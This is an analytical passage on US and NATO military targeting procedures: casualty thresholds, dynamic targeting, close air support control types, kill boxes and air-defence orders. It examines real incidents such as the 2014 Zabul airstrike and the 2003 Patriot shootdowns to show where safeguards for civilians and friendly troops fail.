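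A strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017 shows how much an estimate of civilian harm can miss. The following official account comes from Defense Daily, a trade publication. A US aircraft dropped one guided bomb with a delayed fuze on two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known. A smaller bomb or a different fuze could not have made up for the missing information.

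### Casualty thresholds

A strike needed higher approval if it was expected to cause more civilian casualties than the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). The president or the secretary of defense normally set this value for an operation. In the first edition of the method, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009), the NCV was the "primary decision aid" for casualty estimates.

Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who helped command the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily how such limits began. On 7 October 2001, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, Afghanistan. A military lawyer refused to let the general in charge strike, because nobody could prove that the four people near Omar were his bodyguards. Omar drove away. Some months later, according to Gersten, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numerical limits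 in advance, largely so that commanders could answer their lawyers.

The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. It also varied with the target. Gersten recalled that a strike on Osama bin Laden would have had a limit of 30, while one on a low-level commander typically had a limit of zero.

The Pentagon says it stopped using these values in 2018 and removed them from the method. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The 2018 joint doctrine still requires sensitive targets to be referred to Washington, so some form of threshold survived. The text of the method's 2024 edition does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether a numerical cut-off has returned. The threshold of 5 in the depot example follows the 2015 rules.

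### Does the method turn proportionality into arithmetic?

Gersten believes that the NCV was an attempt to put a number on a moral judgment. He thinks it took too little account of the confusion and speed of war, and that commanders were already trained to make that judgment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answer the broader criticism by saying that a decision to strike or to refer a target upwards will not be made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", or on casualty estimates alone. The French armed forces' doctrine centre similarly presents the method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE, 2014).

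The formula supports the Joint Chiefs' reply because it leaves out military advantage, which the proportionality test weighs against expected civilian harm. Someone still has to judge the military value of destroying the depot, so an estimate of 2 cannot show that a strike is lawful. If the brigade has already reached the coast, even two casualties might be excessive. If the depot is all that keeps the brigade moving, a strike with an estimate of 8 might be lawful although it exceeds the threshold.

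The threshold does, however, determine who makes that judgment. A night estimate of 5 stays with the local commander, while an estimate of 6 goes to Washington. The inputs are much too coarse to support that distinction, because the analyst rounds the affected share of a building to the nearest 5% and the casualty factor has no value between 0.25 and 1. A commander might also treat a low estimate as permission and think less about the people it represents, although the rules do not allow this.

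Referral to a higher rank does not guarantee a second judgment either. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. This is one officer's memory of a single campaign, but if it is accurate, the limit did not replace the commander's judgment and the referral added little scrutiny to it.

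Critics of the Pentagon's decision to drop the NCV think the number was useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that it forced officials to discuss what level of civilian harm was acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired air force general, objected that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. That is mainly an argument against setting the limit too low.

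The estimates also need checking against the harm strikes actually cause. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that Joint Staff research in 2010 and a follow-up study in 2018 both recommended using real-world data. The Pentagon replied that isolating how well one tool works is generally impractical because civilian casualties have many causes. Larry Lewis, who worked on both studies, disagreed, saying researchers had observed differences between predicted and actual harm. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, recalled using old census figures to plan strikes on Iraq in 2003.

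Lewis and Garlasco seem to have the better argument. The Pentagon could compare a sample of its estimates with investigations on the ground without isolating the effect of one tool. Without that comparison, a commander cannot know whether a casualty estimate of 2 is usually too high or too low. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that analysts must never present an estimate as a precise "casualty count".

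## How does dynamic targeting work, and how much of it was decided in advance?

Dynamic targeting can leave staff much less time for checks like those the depot and its clinic required. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staff usually take 72 to 96 hours to develop an air tasking order, which assigns one day's missions to aircraft. When a target appears during that day, they may have to complete the targeting "in minutes".

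Published doctrine explains how a fast strike should work, but more exact figures for how long such strikes have taken are hard to find. The Air Force's chapter on dynamic targeting gives no times from actual strikes. ALSSA, a military centre that writes procedures the services share, has a detailed manual, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), but its distribution is restricted.

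### The six steps

The Joint Chiefs of Staff place six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess) inside phase 5 of the targeting cycle, mission planning and force execution. The steps also apply to planned targets, for which staff mostly use them to confirm earlier decisions. Before a crew bombs a depot, for example, somebody should still check that it is at the recorded location, that destroying it still serves the plan and that the attack won't interfere with friendly operations. The attack may then be changed or cancelled. If nobody planned to strike the target, staff have to make these decisions during the six steps. The steps can overlap, and staff may have to repeat some of them.

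In the find step, staff decide whether something a sensor has detected deserves attention. Sensor operators report it, and intelligence and operations staff compare it with the commander's criteria. If it meets enough of them, they may treat it as a potential target for a dynamic strike, and the process moves on. They may also leave it to the planners for another day, keep watching, or discard it and perhaps add it to the no-strike list. The Air Force tells commanders not to send out sensors without some idea of what they may find, so the search relies on an earlier judgment about where targets are likely to be.

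In the fix step, analysts point more sensors at the object and combine the results to establish what it is, exactly where it is and how long it will stay there. The strike can proceed when they have positive identification and coordinates accurate enough for the weapon. NATO defines positive identification as giving reasonable certainty that something is a valid military objective, and says it has two parts, function and location. Analysts with perfect coordinates for a truck therefore still lack positive identification if they don't know whether it carries a missile or water. According to NATO's 2021 doctrine, the alliance cannot measure precise target coordinates itself and relies on member states to do so.

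Sensor operators track the identified object so that it isn't confused with another. They follow it while others work on the later steps, and continue until the result of the attack is known. If a truck disappears into a tunnel and a similar one comes out, they have to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step. NATO also wants the sensors to provide information on civilians' normal movements. Doing both could be hard with only one camera, because a close view of the truck may not show who is walking up the road.

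The target step determines whether to attack and with what. Operations staff go through a smaller version of phases 2 to 4, from validation to the choice of weapon, and make sure friendly forces are out of the way. Someone with engagement authority must then approve the strike. The Air Force says the target step can be the longest because it has so many requirements.

In the engage step, a command post sends the order, and the crew must receive and understand it. The crew and controllers also have to establish that the object is still what the approving officer believed it was. US doctrine calls this combat identification, and the Air Force divides it into three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or aircraft it is; and, when possible, what its operators intend to do. The third level involves inference, for example from the direction the object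 is moving.

A crew on a planned mission normally has authority to engage its target before it takes off, subject to that day's rules and instructions. For a target that wasn't in the tasking order, the crew may need clearance from a control aircraft or from a controller near the troops. A crew may therefore have less formal freedom in a dynamic strike than in a planned one.

The assess step gives a first estimate of whether the weapon hit and what damage it did. This estimate generally isn't enough to justify a second attack, though a confirmed miss can justify one, depending on the target's priority and the weapons left. NATO adds a step before assess, called "exploit", for taking advantage of any opportunity the strike created.

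### When must somebody identify the target?

Under NATO's 2016 doctrine, targeting staff obtain "final positive identification" during phase 5. Italy entered a reservation, maintaining that only dynamic targeting always requires identification in phase 5, specifically in the fix step. (The reservation cites the next paragraph of the doctrine, on assessment, apparently by mistake.) Italy did not say when staff should identify a planned target, but its wording allows them to do so before phase 5.

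This could decide whether anyone has to check the depot again on the night of the attack. Italy's position is partly reasonable, because analysts with several days and many images can probably identify a repair hall better than a crew flying over it in the dark. But an identification made on Monday would miss a food charity that moved in on Wednesday. The US method seems to cover both risks, because it requires positive identification before staff estimate collateral damage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff also list positive identification as a product of the fix step.

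NATO's 2021 edition leaves out the sentence about final identification in phase 5. It also lists no Italian reservation, although NATO warns that the list may be incomplete. It isn't clear whether Italy's objection led to the change. The 2021 edition does say that sensors should maintain positive identification while they track the target, which suggests that an identification can lapse.

### What must exist before the target appears

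A fast strike depends on the first four phases, including the commander's guidance from phase 1. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want that guidance to explain how much risk is acceptable clearly enough that someone on the scene can act on it when there is no time to coordinate fully.

NATO puts much of this guidance into a matrix with one row for each type of time-sensitive target. The sample matrix has a row for a mobile launcher loaded with a Scud, a Soviet-designed ballistic missile. The launcher takes priority over all planned targets. The joint task force commander holds engagement authority, the accepted risk to friendly forces is "high", and the authorised collateral damage level is 5. If the launcher is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, forces are to attack it immediately with any available means.

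Most of the decision to strike has already been made for anyone who applies that row. The exception is identification, where the entry is only "J2, J3 input", meaning that the intelligence and operations staffs contribute, with no standard of evidence given. The sample also lists detention as a desired effect on the launcher. This makes little sense for a vehicle and is probably a mistake, which in a real matrix someone would have to notice in the middle of a strike.

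The table shows what could happen in the minutes available if part of the guidance is missing or out of date. Most of the consequences are inferences from the procedures.

| Needed in advance | If it is missing | If it is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Types of time-sensitive target | Staff can't use the special procedure. In NATO, a type outside the approved target sets must go to the North Atlantic Council first | Crews abandon other missions for something that no longer matters much |
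| Priorities | Staff argue about which mission should lose its aircraft | The aircraft leave a more important target |
| Identification criteria | The approving officer has to set a standard on the spot | The enemy has new vehicles or decoys, and the criteria fit the wrong objects |
| Acceptable risk | Staff must ask the commander or guess | Staff apply the tolerance of a major war to a limited operation |
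| Delegated authority | Somebody has to reach the commander | The request goes to an officer who no longer holds the authority |
| No-strike data | Analysts must spot protected buildings on live video | A new clinic is missing, or an abandoned one still blocks the strike |
| Collateral damage estimates for likely places and weapons | An analyst starts from the beginning, or the opportunity passes | The estimate describes people and buildings as they were months ago |

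Out-of-date guidance is probably more dangerous to civilians than missing guidance. When guidance is missing, somebody notices and has to ask, wait or knowingly take a risk. An old estimate looks much like a new one unless somebody checks the date, and using it causes no delay.

The Air Force suggests preparing for dynamic targeting by keeping armed aircraft and tankers ready and agreeing on kill boxes, areas where aircraft may attack without further coordination with the commander who set them up. In NATO, the holder of the alliance's engagement authority may approve a strike, but the country that owns the aircraft may also have to agree to their use. If nobody has settled this beforehand, a call to a national representative could take up much of the time available.

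### Twelve minutes with a missile launcher

Suppose the enemy in the depot example also has mobile missile launchers. All the details are invented. At 1.40 in the morning, an unarmed drone's camera shows a long vehicle stopping in a field near a farmhouse. Analysts know from earlier launches that a crew takes about twelve minutes to stop, fire and drive away.

The joint force commander has already designated loaded launchers as time-sensitive targets and requires two independent kinds of evidence to identify one. If a launcher is outside a town and the collateral damage estimate is low, the chief of combat operations, who runs the current day's air missions, can approve the strike. The joint force commander delegated that authority through the air component commander. Under NATO's sample matrix, the joint commander would have had to approve the strike.

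Identification takes three minutes. The drone's infrared camera shows a load shaped like a missile, and another aircraft picks up a radio signal that launcher crews use. The checks and approval take five more minutes. The nearest armed aircraft are on their way to bomb the depot and would need six minutes to reach the field. Done one after another, these stages would take 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 minutes, and the launcher would be gone by then.

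The staff therefore divert the aircraft at minute three, before anybody has approved a strike. The chief approves it at minute eight, the aircraft arrive at minute nine and the bomb lands before minute eleven. The Air Force recommends overlapping steps like this to save time. But the chief then decides with aircraft a minute away and the depot mission already disrupted, which may make it harder to refuse.

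| Decision | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Are loaded launchers worth diverting aircraft for? | Earlier | The joint force commander designated them as time-sensitive |
| Where should the drone search? | Earlier | Intelligence staff marked likely launch areas |
| How much evidence is enough? | Earlier | The commander required two independent kinds |
| Is this vehicle a loaded launcher? | Now | Analysts compare the video and the radio signal |
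| Do the intelligence agencies agree? | Skipped | Even an urgent vote can take 48 hours |
| How does this target rank against the others? | Earlier | The order of priorities replaces a discussion at the coordination board |
| Which aircraft should go? | Now | Combat operations staff divert the depot mission |
| Which bomb and fuze suit the target? | Mostly skipped | The crew uses the bombs it was carrying for the depot |
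| How many civilians might the strike harm? | Mostly earlier | Staff use an existing estimate for farms in the area and look for people on the video |
| Would the attack be lawful, and do the rules permit it? | Now | A legal adviser applies existing rules to the new facts |
| Should the strike go ahead? | Now | The chief of combat operations approves it |
| Is it still the same vehicle? | Now | The drone operator and the attacking crew check before release |

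The Air Force warns that crews on dynamic strikes may give less thought to fuzes and the direction of attack, and may have to use weapons poorly suited to the target. Here, the bombs have delayed fuzes because they were meant to go through the depot's roof. In a soft field they might explode below ground, which would reduce the danger from fragments at the farmhouse but could leave the launcher able to fire. Using the bombs on the launcher also leaves the depot standing for another night.

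The identification could go wrong if the vehicle were a fuel tanker. At night, its long tank might look like a missile, and the radio signal might come from a launcher hidden half a kilometre away. The two kinds of evidence would then be independent but refer to different vehicles. Nobody could have foreseen this case when the commander required two kinds of evidence, so the analysts have to notice it within three minutes.

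If the second aircraft weren't available, the chief could refuse to strike, in which case the missile might kill people at its destination, or ask the commander to waive the requirement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander may tolerate more risk to civilians to strike weapons of mass destruction quickly during a major campaign. The pressure to accept one piece of evidence for a launcher would be similar, and strongest when the missile seemed most dangerous.

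The existing estimate is based on the farmhouse being empty, because its residents fled in the spring. If a family has since returned, they are asleep indoors and the drone may not show them. The chief sees a low estimate and has no reason to question it. The launcher might leave before a new one is ready.

Soldiers in the launcher's path might not have to wait for any of this. NATO's targeting procedures do not limit the use of necessary and proportionate force in self-defence, and NATO has a separate category, "combat engagement", for action too immediate even for dynamic targeting. But describing a strike as self-defence does not reveal how a government chose the targets. *US launches ‘self-defense’ strikes against Iran amid ongoing ceasefire* (Ceder, 2026) reports that on 25 May US forces attacked Iranian missile launch sites and boats that they said were trying to lay mines. A force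 could plan an attack on a launch site days ahead or decide on it within minutes, and call it self-defence in either case.

### Compressed, merged and inherited judgments

In the launcher example, people still make the three judgments under most time pressure: whether the vehicle is a launcher, whether the attack would be lawful and whether the military advantage justifies the expected harm. They make the last two within five minutes, alongside checks of the airspace and the weapon, and they probably have no time to look for evidence that the vehicle is not a launcher.

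The validating officer, the coordination board and the joint force commander could each object to striking the depot. For the launcher, the chief of combat operations does the work of all three, with advice from a lawyer and the intelligence staff. The Air Force prefers one team to handle all dynamic targets, because separate teams might not share information. That makes sense for coordination, but it also means that fewer people review a target without having already worked on it.

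An armed drone could merge the roles further. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect that a single aircraft may be able to carry out all six steps. An officer outside the crew may still have to approve the strike, but that officer may see only the crew's video and hear only the crew's description of it. If the crew mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, the officer may not catch the mistake, and the same crew may then report the burning tanker as a destroyed launcher.

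The chief and the crew inherit everything else, including the launcher's priority, the standard of evidence, the accepted risk and the assumption that the farmhouse is empty. They could challenge any of these, but can question perhaps one before the launcher leaves, and they have to know which one is wrong. The staff have a better chance of catching the mistake about the farmhouse beforehand, provided the commander has somebody regularly check whether families have returned to the likely launch areas.

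## How much control does a ground controller keep over an air strike?

In the launcher example, the chief of combat operations approved the strike and the crew carried it out. If friendly soldiers had been in the next field, a third person would have had to clear the crew to release its bombs. The strike would then have been close air support, which is air attack on enemy targets so near friendly forces that the crew must coordinate each attack in detail with those forces' fire and movement. Staff often assign aircraft to close air support a day ahead without knowing what the aircraft will attack, so a planned mission can end in a dynamic strike.

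The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3* sets out the American rules and had public editions in 2014 and 2019. The current text is not public, so some details below may have changed. NATO uses the same three types of control. The latest listed edition of its procedures manual dates from April 2019, according to GlobalSpec's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures for Close Air Support and Air Interdiction*. The listing doesn't describe that edition, so small differences from the American rules are hard to check.

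### Who approves, who clears and who may refuse

The ground commander whose troops need the support approves the target and is responsible for that decision. A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), usually a specialist who travels with the troops, directs the aircraft and clears the crew to release weapons. The crew may still refuse, for example because it can't find the target or thinks friendly troops are too close.

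The controller's clearance is separate from the commander's approval. It permits a particular aircraft to release its weapons on a particular run. A controller can therefore withhold clearance for a valid target because the aircraft is pointing at the wrong place. Under NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), which sets the standard for controllers, a forward observer who directs artillery fire is not qualified to give this clearance but can still tell the controller what is happening at the target.

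A target is "danger close" when the weapon could injure friendly troops. The commander must then accept the risk personally by giving his or her initials, which the controller passes to the crew.

Before the attack, the controller gives the crew a nine-line brief. The brief includes the target's description, elevation and location, and the direction and distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops. The crew reads back the elevation, the location and any restrictions so the controller can catch a wrong number. The controller also announces the type of control.

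### The three types of control

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller must see | Both the aircraft and the target, on every attack | Not necessarily either, but the controller needs current information on the target from a person or sensor that can observe it | Neither, though the target information must still go through the ground commander's staff |
| What one clearance covers | One attack | One attack | Several attacks within one engagement |
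| Restrictions | Set as needed, such as a direction of attack | Set as needed | Always set, such as a time limit, an area or a kind of target |
| Words of clearance | "Cleared hot" | "Cleared hot" | "Cleared to engage" |

In a hypothetical case, three enemy armoured vehicles in a quarry are firing at a company of soldiers 900 metres away. The company commander approves an attack on the vehicles.

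Under Type 1, the controller stands on a rise with a clear view of the quarry and the sky. The pilot starts the attack run and calls "in" with the direction. The controller sees that the aircraft's nose points at the quarry, not the company, checks the vehicles again and says "cleared hot". Until the pilot releases the bomb, the controller can stop the attack by calling "abort". After release, nobody can stop an unguided bomb, but a crew guiding a bomb by laser may still be able to steer it away. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a discussion of such post-launch aborts in 2014. Attacking the next vehicle requires another run and another clearance.

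Under Type 2, low cloud hides the aircraft and a ridge hides the quarry from the controller. A scout who can see the vehicles describes them by radio. The pilot still calls "in", and the controller still clears each attack separately but can no longer judge the bomb's path by looking at the aircraft. An abort may also take longer. Suppose the scout needs six seconds to report that a bus has entered the quarry and the controller needs four to call the abort. If the bus appears nine seconds before release, the abort call comes one second after it.

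Under Type 3, the controller clears the crew to attack armoured vehicles inside the quarry for the next fifteen minutes, flying only from east to west. The crew reports that it is starting the engagement and attacks each vehicle without asking again. The controller listens on the radio and can call an abort at any time; otherwise the attacks continue. If an ambulance drives in after the first bomb, the crew may be the only people who can stop the next one from hitting it. Type 3 control resembles permission to attack anything hostile in an area, except that it covers a single engagement and a controller stays in contact.

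### Choosing a type

Controllers choose a type of control by weighing the risk to friendly troops against the circumstances, and they can change it during a mission. A lesson from the Marine Corps Training Command lists reasons for preferring to control an attack by eye, including troops already under fire, a language barrier with a foreign crew, and doubts about the crew's ability or the aircraft. Most of these are reasons to distrust someone else's information, which suggests that controllers prefer to see for themselves partly because they doubt the crew.

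The crew can aim in either of two ways under any of the three types of control. In a "bomb on target" attack, the crew aims at a target or mark that it can see, directly or through a sensor. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, the crew sends the weapon to a set of coordinates and need not see anything there. A controller under Type 1 could therefore watch an aircraft bomb coordinates that its pilot can't see, while a crew under Type 3 could pick out every vehicle by eye.

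### Do the types form a scale of human control?

The types can reasonably be read this way because, from Type 1 to Type 3, the controller needs to see less and one clearance allows more. If the crew drops one bomb on each of the three vehicles, the controller makes three decisions under Type 1 or 2 but one under Type 3. Under Type 1, the controller also sees the target without relying on a scout's description or a video link.

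But a controller can see a target without knowing what it is. From 900 metres, a controller might see three vehicles without noticing that one is an ambulance, while another using Type 2 control might recognise it at once on drone video. The types don't measure how good the controller's information is, and the same type covers very different situations. Brady (2020) discusses a Type 2 strike controlled from hundreds of kilometres away. He considers it a misuse of close air support procedures, which he argues are meant to reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops.

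That purpose also limits what the types of control can show about civilians. The Marine Corps lesson lists three conditions for saying "cleared hot" under Type 1: the controller has seen the target, the controller has judged from the aircraft's path that the attack won't affect friendly forces, and the crew has seen the target or a mark on it. None of these conditions concerns civilians, whom the commander, controller and crew must protect under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

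Type 3 therefore gives the controller less control over each attack, though the crew still decides every time. Types 1 and 2 are harder to rank because the controller has the same number of chances to refuse under both. Which type allows better judgment depends on what the controller can see and what the sensors can detect.

### The B-1B strike in Zabul

On 9 June 2014, a US bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier in Zabul province, Afghanistan. The account below comes from U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014), which has many redactions.

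American and Afghan troops had spent the day searching a valley and were waiting for helicopters to collect them. A B-1B bomber with a crew of four was circling above to protect them. At 7.49 pm, one group reported that it was under fire. Its leader, Staff Sergeant Jason McDonald, sent some of his men up a nearby ridge to get them out of the low ground, and later joined them. Somebody in the task force heard by radio that the group had split, but the news did not effectively reach everyone directing the strike.

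The ground commander and the controller were more than a kilometre away. The crew saw muzzle flashes on the ridge and did not ask anyone whether they might come from friendly troops. The controller told the crew that only friendly troops were wearing infrared strobes, small flashing lights that are invisible to the naked eye. The crew looked through its targeting pod, a camera under the aircraft, and reported no strobes. At least one man on the ridge had a working strobe on his helmet, but the pod could not detect it because the strobes emit light at wavelengths of 0.81 to 0.91 microns and the pod could detect marking devices only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns.

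One of the pilots also searched through night-vision goggles. These can detect strobes from up to 7,000 metres away, but the bomber was more than 8,000 metres from the ridge.

| Time | Event | What could have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 7.54 pm | The crew reports muzzle flashes about 150 metres from the group's known position | Asking the group whether any of its men were on the ridge |
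| 8.00 pm | The crew reports no strobes | Knowing what the pod could detect |
| 8.01 pm | The nine-line brief puts the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target | Comparing this with their last reported position, about 140 metres southeast of it |
| 8.07 pm | The crew asks whether the troops are still 300 metres west, and the controller says they are | Asking why the position had changed |
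| Next ten minutes or so | Three attack runs fail because of problems with the weapon settings and the radio | Checking again who was on the ridge and whether the group was still under fire |
| 8.20 pm | Another aircraft relays "cleared hot" three times | Withholding clearance, calling an abort or refusing to release |

The crew then dropped two bombs and reported 45 seconds to impact. (The investigation's summary puts the impact at 9.21 pm, evidently a slip for 8.21.) One bomb hit the intended coordinates and the other landed eight metres away because somebody had entered a number incorrectly. The crew also had laser-guided bombs, which it could have redirected in flight. These would have allowed a few more seconds to abort, but nobody seems to have recognised the mistake until after the explosion. Central Command concluded that the choice of bomb made no difference.

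The investigators could not hear which type of control the controller announced. Type 2 seems most likely, because the controller cleared a single attack with the words "cleared hot" and could hardly have seen a bomber circling in the dark about 12,000 feet above the ground.

### Which safeguards failed?

The ground commander approved the target, the controller gave clearance in the correct words, and the crew released the bombs only after receiving it. The procedure requires all three to agree, but they were relying largely on the same camera. The controller identified the target using only an intermittent video feed from the bomber's pod, which Central Command judged unreasonable. His clearance therefore added little to what the crew already believed.

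The crew discussed whether the target was danger close, but nobody raised it with the controller. He understood the term to mean within 300 metres, although he believed troops could reduce that to 100 metres by taking cover. If he had declared the target danger close, the commander would have had to give his initials, which might have prompted him to ask exactly where his men were. The crew also failed to read back the direction of attack, which the rules in Afghanistan required.

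The case supports both sides of the argument about the types of control. A controller with night-vision goggles and a clear view of the ridge might well have seen the strobe that the pod did not detect, so direct sight could have been more useful than the video. But terrain blocked the view between some of the positions, and a radio call to the soldiers below the ridge could have settled the question without anyone seeing the target. The team had tried to get an observer to accompany McDonald's group, but the unit it asked had none to spare.

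Central Command found that the commander reasonably believed his troops were under attack and that a strike in self-defence was justified under the rules of engagement. But it also found that the identification of the ridge as an enemy position, which was mistaken, fell short of "reasonable certainty".

The investigators called the deaths avoidable and criticised the whole team, none of whom had challenged the new friendly position. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the Army's special operations command decided not to relieve or discipline the team's leader and sergeant. The Air Force later cleared the bomber crew, according to The Washington Times (2015). Aircrews, controllers and ground units commonly believed that the pod could detect strobes, and the relevant manuals did not mention that it could not. On 21 June, while the investigation was still under way, aircrews received a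 notice about what their equipment could detect.

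## Can permission to strike be given for an area instead of a target?

Under Type 3 control, a crew may attack several targets on one clearance while a controller listens on the radio. Farther from friendly troops, a commander can set up a kill box, a block of ground and airspace where crews need no controller and need not check with that commander before each attack. *Joint Fire Support* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019) states that a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". It gives the same warning about free-fire areas, where forces may fire any weapon without further coordination and aircraft may jettison bombs.

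The services' current manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so some details below may be out of date. (ALSA is an earlier name for ALSSA.)

### Who sets one up, and what it removes

The component commander supported by the strikes sets up the kill box, on the joint force commander's authority and after consulting the other commanders affected. The staff then announce its type, start time and duration. The Joint Chiefs give no standard duration. Planners normally take the boundaries from a map grid (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, *Kill Box Update*, 2008), but they can also follow a river or ridge, or draw a circle around a point.

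A kill box mainly removes the land commander's approval of each strike. Land commanders usually draw a "fire support coordination line" across the map ahead of their troops. Aircraft normally need the land commander's approval, in near real time, to strike on the near side of that line, but in a kill box they need neither that approval nor a controller's clearance. The commander's approval mainly protects friendly troops, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe it as a way of revalidating the mission, so a kill box removes one chance to notice that a target should no longer be attacked.

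Boxes come in two colours. A blue box is for attacks from the air. A purple box also allows artillery and rocket fire into it, usually with a minimum altitude for aircraft and a maximum height for the shells' path. The colours therefore show how planners keep shells away from aircraft, not how many civilians are in the box.

In the depot example, suppose the enemy brigade has started down a valley road towards the coast. The land commander opens a blue kill box over the valley, 18 kilometres on each side, from two until six in the morning. At three, a crew sees six heavy transporters on the road with a bus close behind them.

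| Question | Without a kill box | In the open kill box |
|---|---|---|
| Are friendly troops in the way? | The land commander's staff check before the strike | The staff have kept troops out of the valley in advance |
| Could friendly shells hit the aircraft? | Staff check before the strike | Artillery does not fire into the box |
| Are the transporters a lawful target? | The crew and the approving officer judge, and the land staff may object | The crew and the approving officer judge |
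| Is a protected place nearby? | Somebody must check | Somebody must check |
| Would the harm to the people on the bus be excessive? | Somebody must judge | Somebody must judge |

### What still applies inside the box

A dynamic strike in an open kill box still needs positive identification and validation. The U.S. Air Force says that, before such a strike, operations staff should review collateral damage, the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike and restricted target lists, and coordination measures such as kill boxes. An open kill box deals only with the coordination measures.

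The Joint Chiefs allow for a crew that holds target engagement authority itself, so the approving officer could be in the aircraft. The crew over the valley would then decide on its own whether to strike the transporters. But that authority would have to be delegated separately, and a crew without it would still have to call for approval, even in an open box.

The no-strike list protects a village clinic in the valley only if the crew knows the clinic is on it. The Joint Chiefs want staff to turn such entries into measures on the map, and warn that failing to do so may kill civilians. One such measure is a no-fire area, which forces may not fire into unless the headquarters that set it up approves the particular mission or an enemy inside it attacks friendly troops. Those troops may then respond with the minimum force needed. A kill box can therefore contain no-fire areas. The bus is not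 on any list, so the crew has to notice it.

### Kill boxes in Iraq

According to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022), American planners used kill boxes in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s. In the 1991 war against Iraq, the air component used them to attack ground forces and mobile targets beyond the fire support coordination line. Each box measured 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude. Neuenswander and colleagues write "30 degree", but this is evidently a slip, since they give the length as 30 nautical miles. At Kuwait's latitude, each box was about 56 by 48 kilometres, an area slightly larger than Luxembourg.

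Nobody could have judged everything inside an area that size in advance. Air Force "killer scouts" supplied information on targets to the crews assigned to particular boxes and kept their aircraft apart. The boxes mainly organised air traffic, and people still had to find and choose the targets.

For the 2003 invasion, planners could divide each kill box into nine "keypads", each ten nautical miles on a side. When a box was open, the land component kept its shells and rockets below an agreed altitude there. But staff called every square of the grid a kill box, open or not, and might send an aircraft to one just to refuel. An order to fly to a kill box was therefore not necessarily permission to attack.

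After the invasion, officers recommended using the term "kill box" only for areas where aircraft were supposed to attack. Some thought the term too barbaric, but it stayed in use. The 2005 manual separated the boxes from the map grid and introduced the two colours.

Kill box doctrine was written on the assumption that command software would be updated to support it, but it was not. The system that produces the airspace control order, the document that tells crews what each part of the airspace is reserved for, had no code for a kill box. According to Fillman and DeFore, nobody recognised the problem until 2020, by which time the 2014 and 2018 manuals contained instructions that staff could not carry out on their systems. A 2021 test produced a workable format, but staff still have to track by hand which boxes are open. A crew that wrongly believes a kill box is open until seven could bomb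 friendly troops who entered it at six.

### Zones and weapons-control orders in air defence

Air defenders also use areas to save time. Surface-to-air missile batteries are normally responsible for attacking enemy aircraft in a missile engagement zone, and fighters are in a fighter engagement zone. Both may operate in a joint engagement zone. These are the long-standing definitions, but the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* mentions a new joint publication of April 2023, which may word them differently.

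A zone settles who should shoot, and a weapons-control order sets how sure the shooter must be. The three orders have these usual meanings:

| Order | What the crew may fire at | If an aircraft does not answer an identification signal |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly | The crew may fire unless other evidence shows that the aircraft is friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has identified as hostile | The crew needs evidence that the aircraft is hostile |
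| Weapons hold | Only an attacker, in self-defence, or a target it has a formal order to engage | The crew waits for an order unless the aircraft attacks |

"Weapons free" is closer to the popular idea of a kill box than a real kill box is. A crew over the valley needs reasonable certainty that the transporters are a lawful target, whereas a missile crew under weapons free may fire at an aircraft it has not identified. The rules of engagement and the law of war still apply, so a commander needs good reason to believe that no friendly or civilian aircraft will be in the zone. The decision to fire at a particular aircraft rests largely on that belief. If an airliner strays into the zone or a friendly pilot's transponder fails, the belief is wrong for that aircraft, and the missile crew may have no way to tell.

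### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. They had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The published findings show that friendly aircraft can be shot down when one set of identification rules covers everything that flies within a battery's reach, but they do not attribute the losses to a weapons-control order or an engagement zone.

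The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened as a British Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The Patriot's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification signal, got no reply and fired.

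Most of the causes were in place before that minute began:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about.
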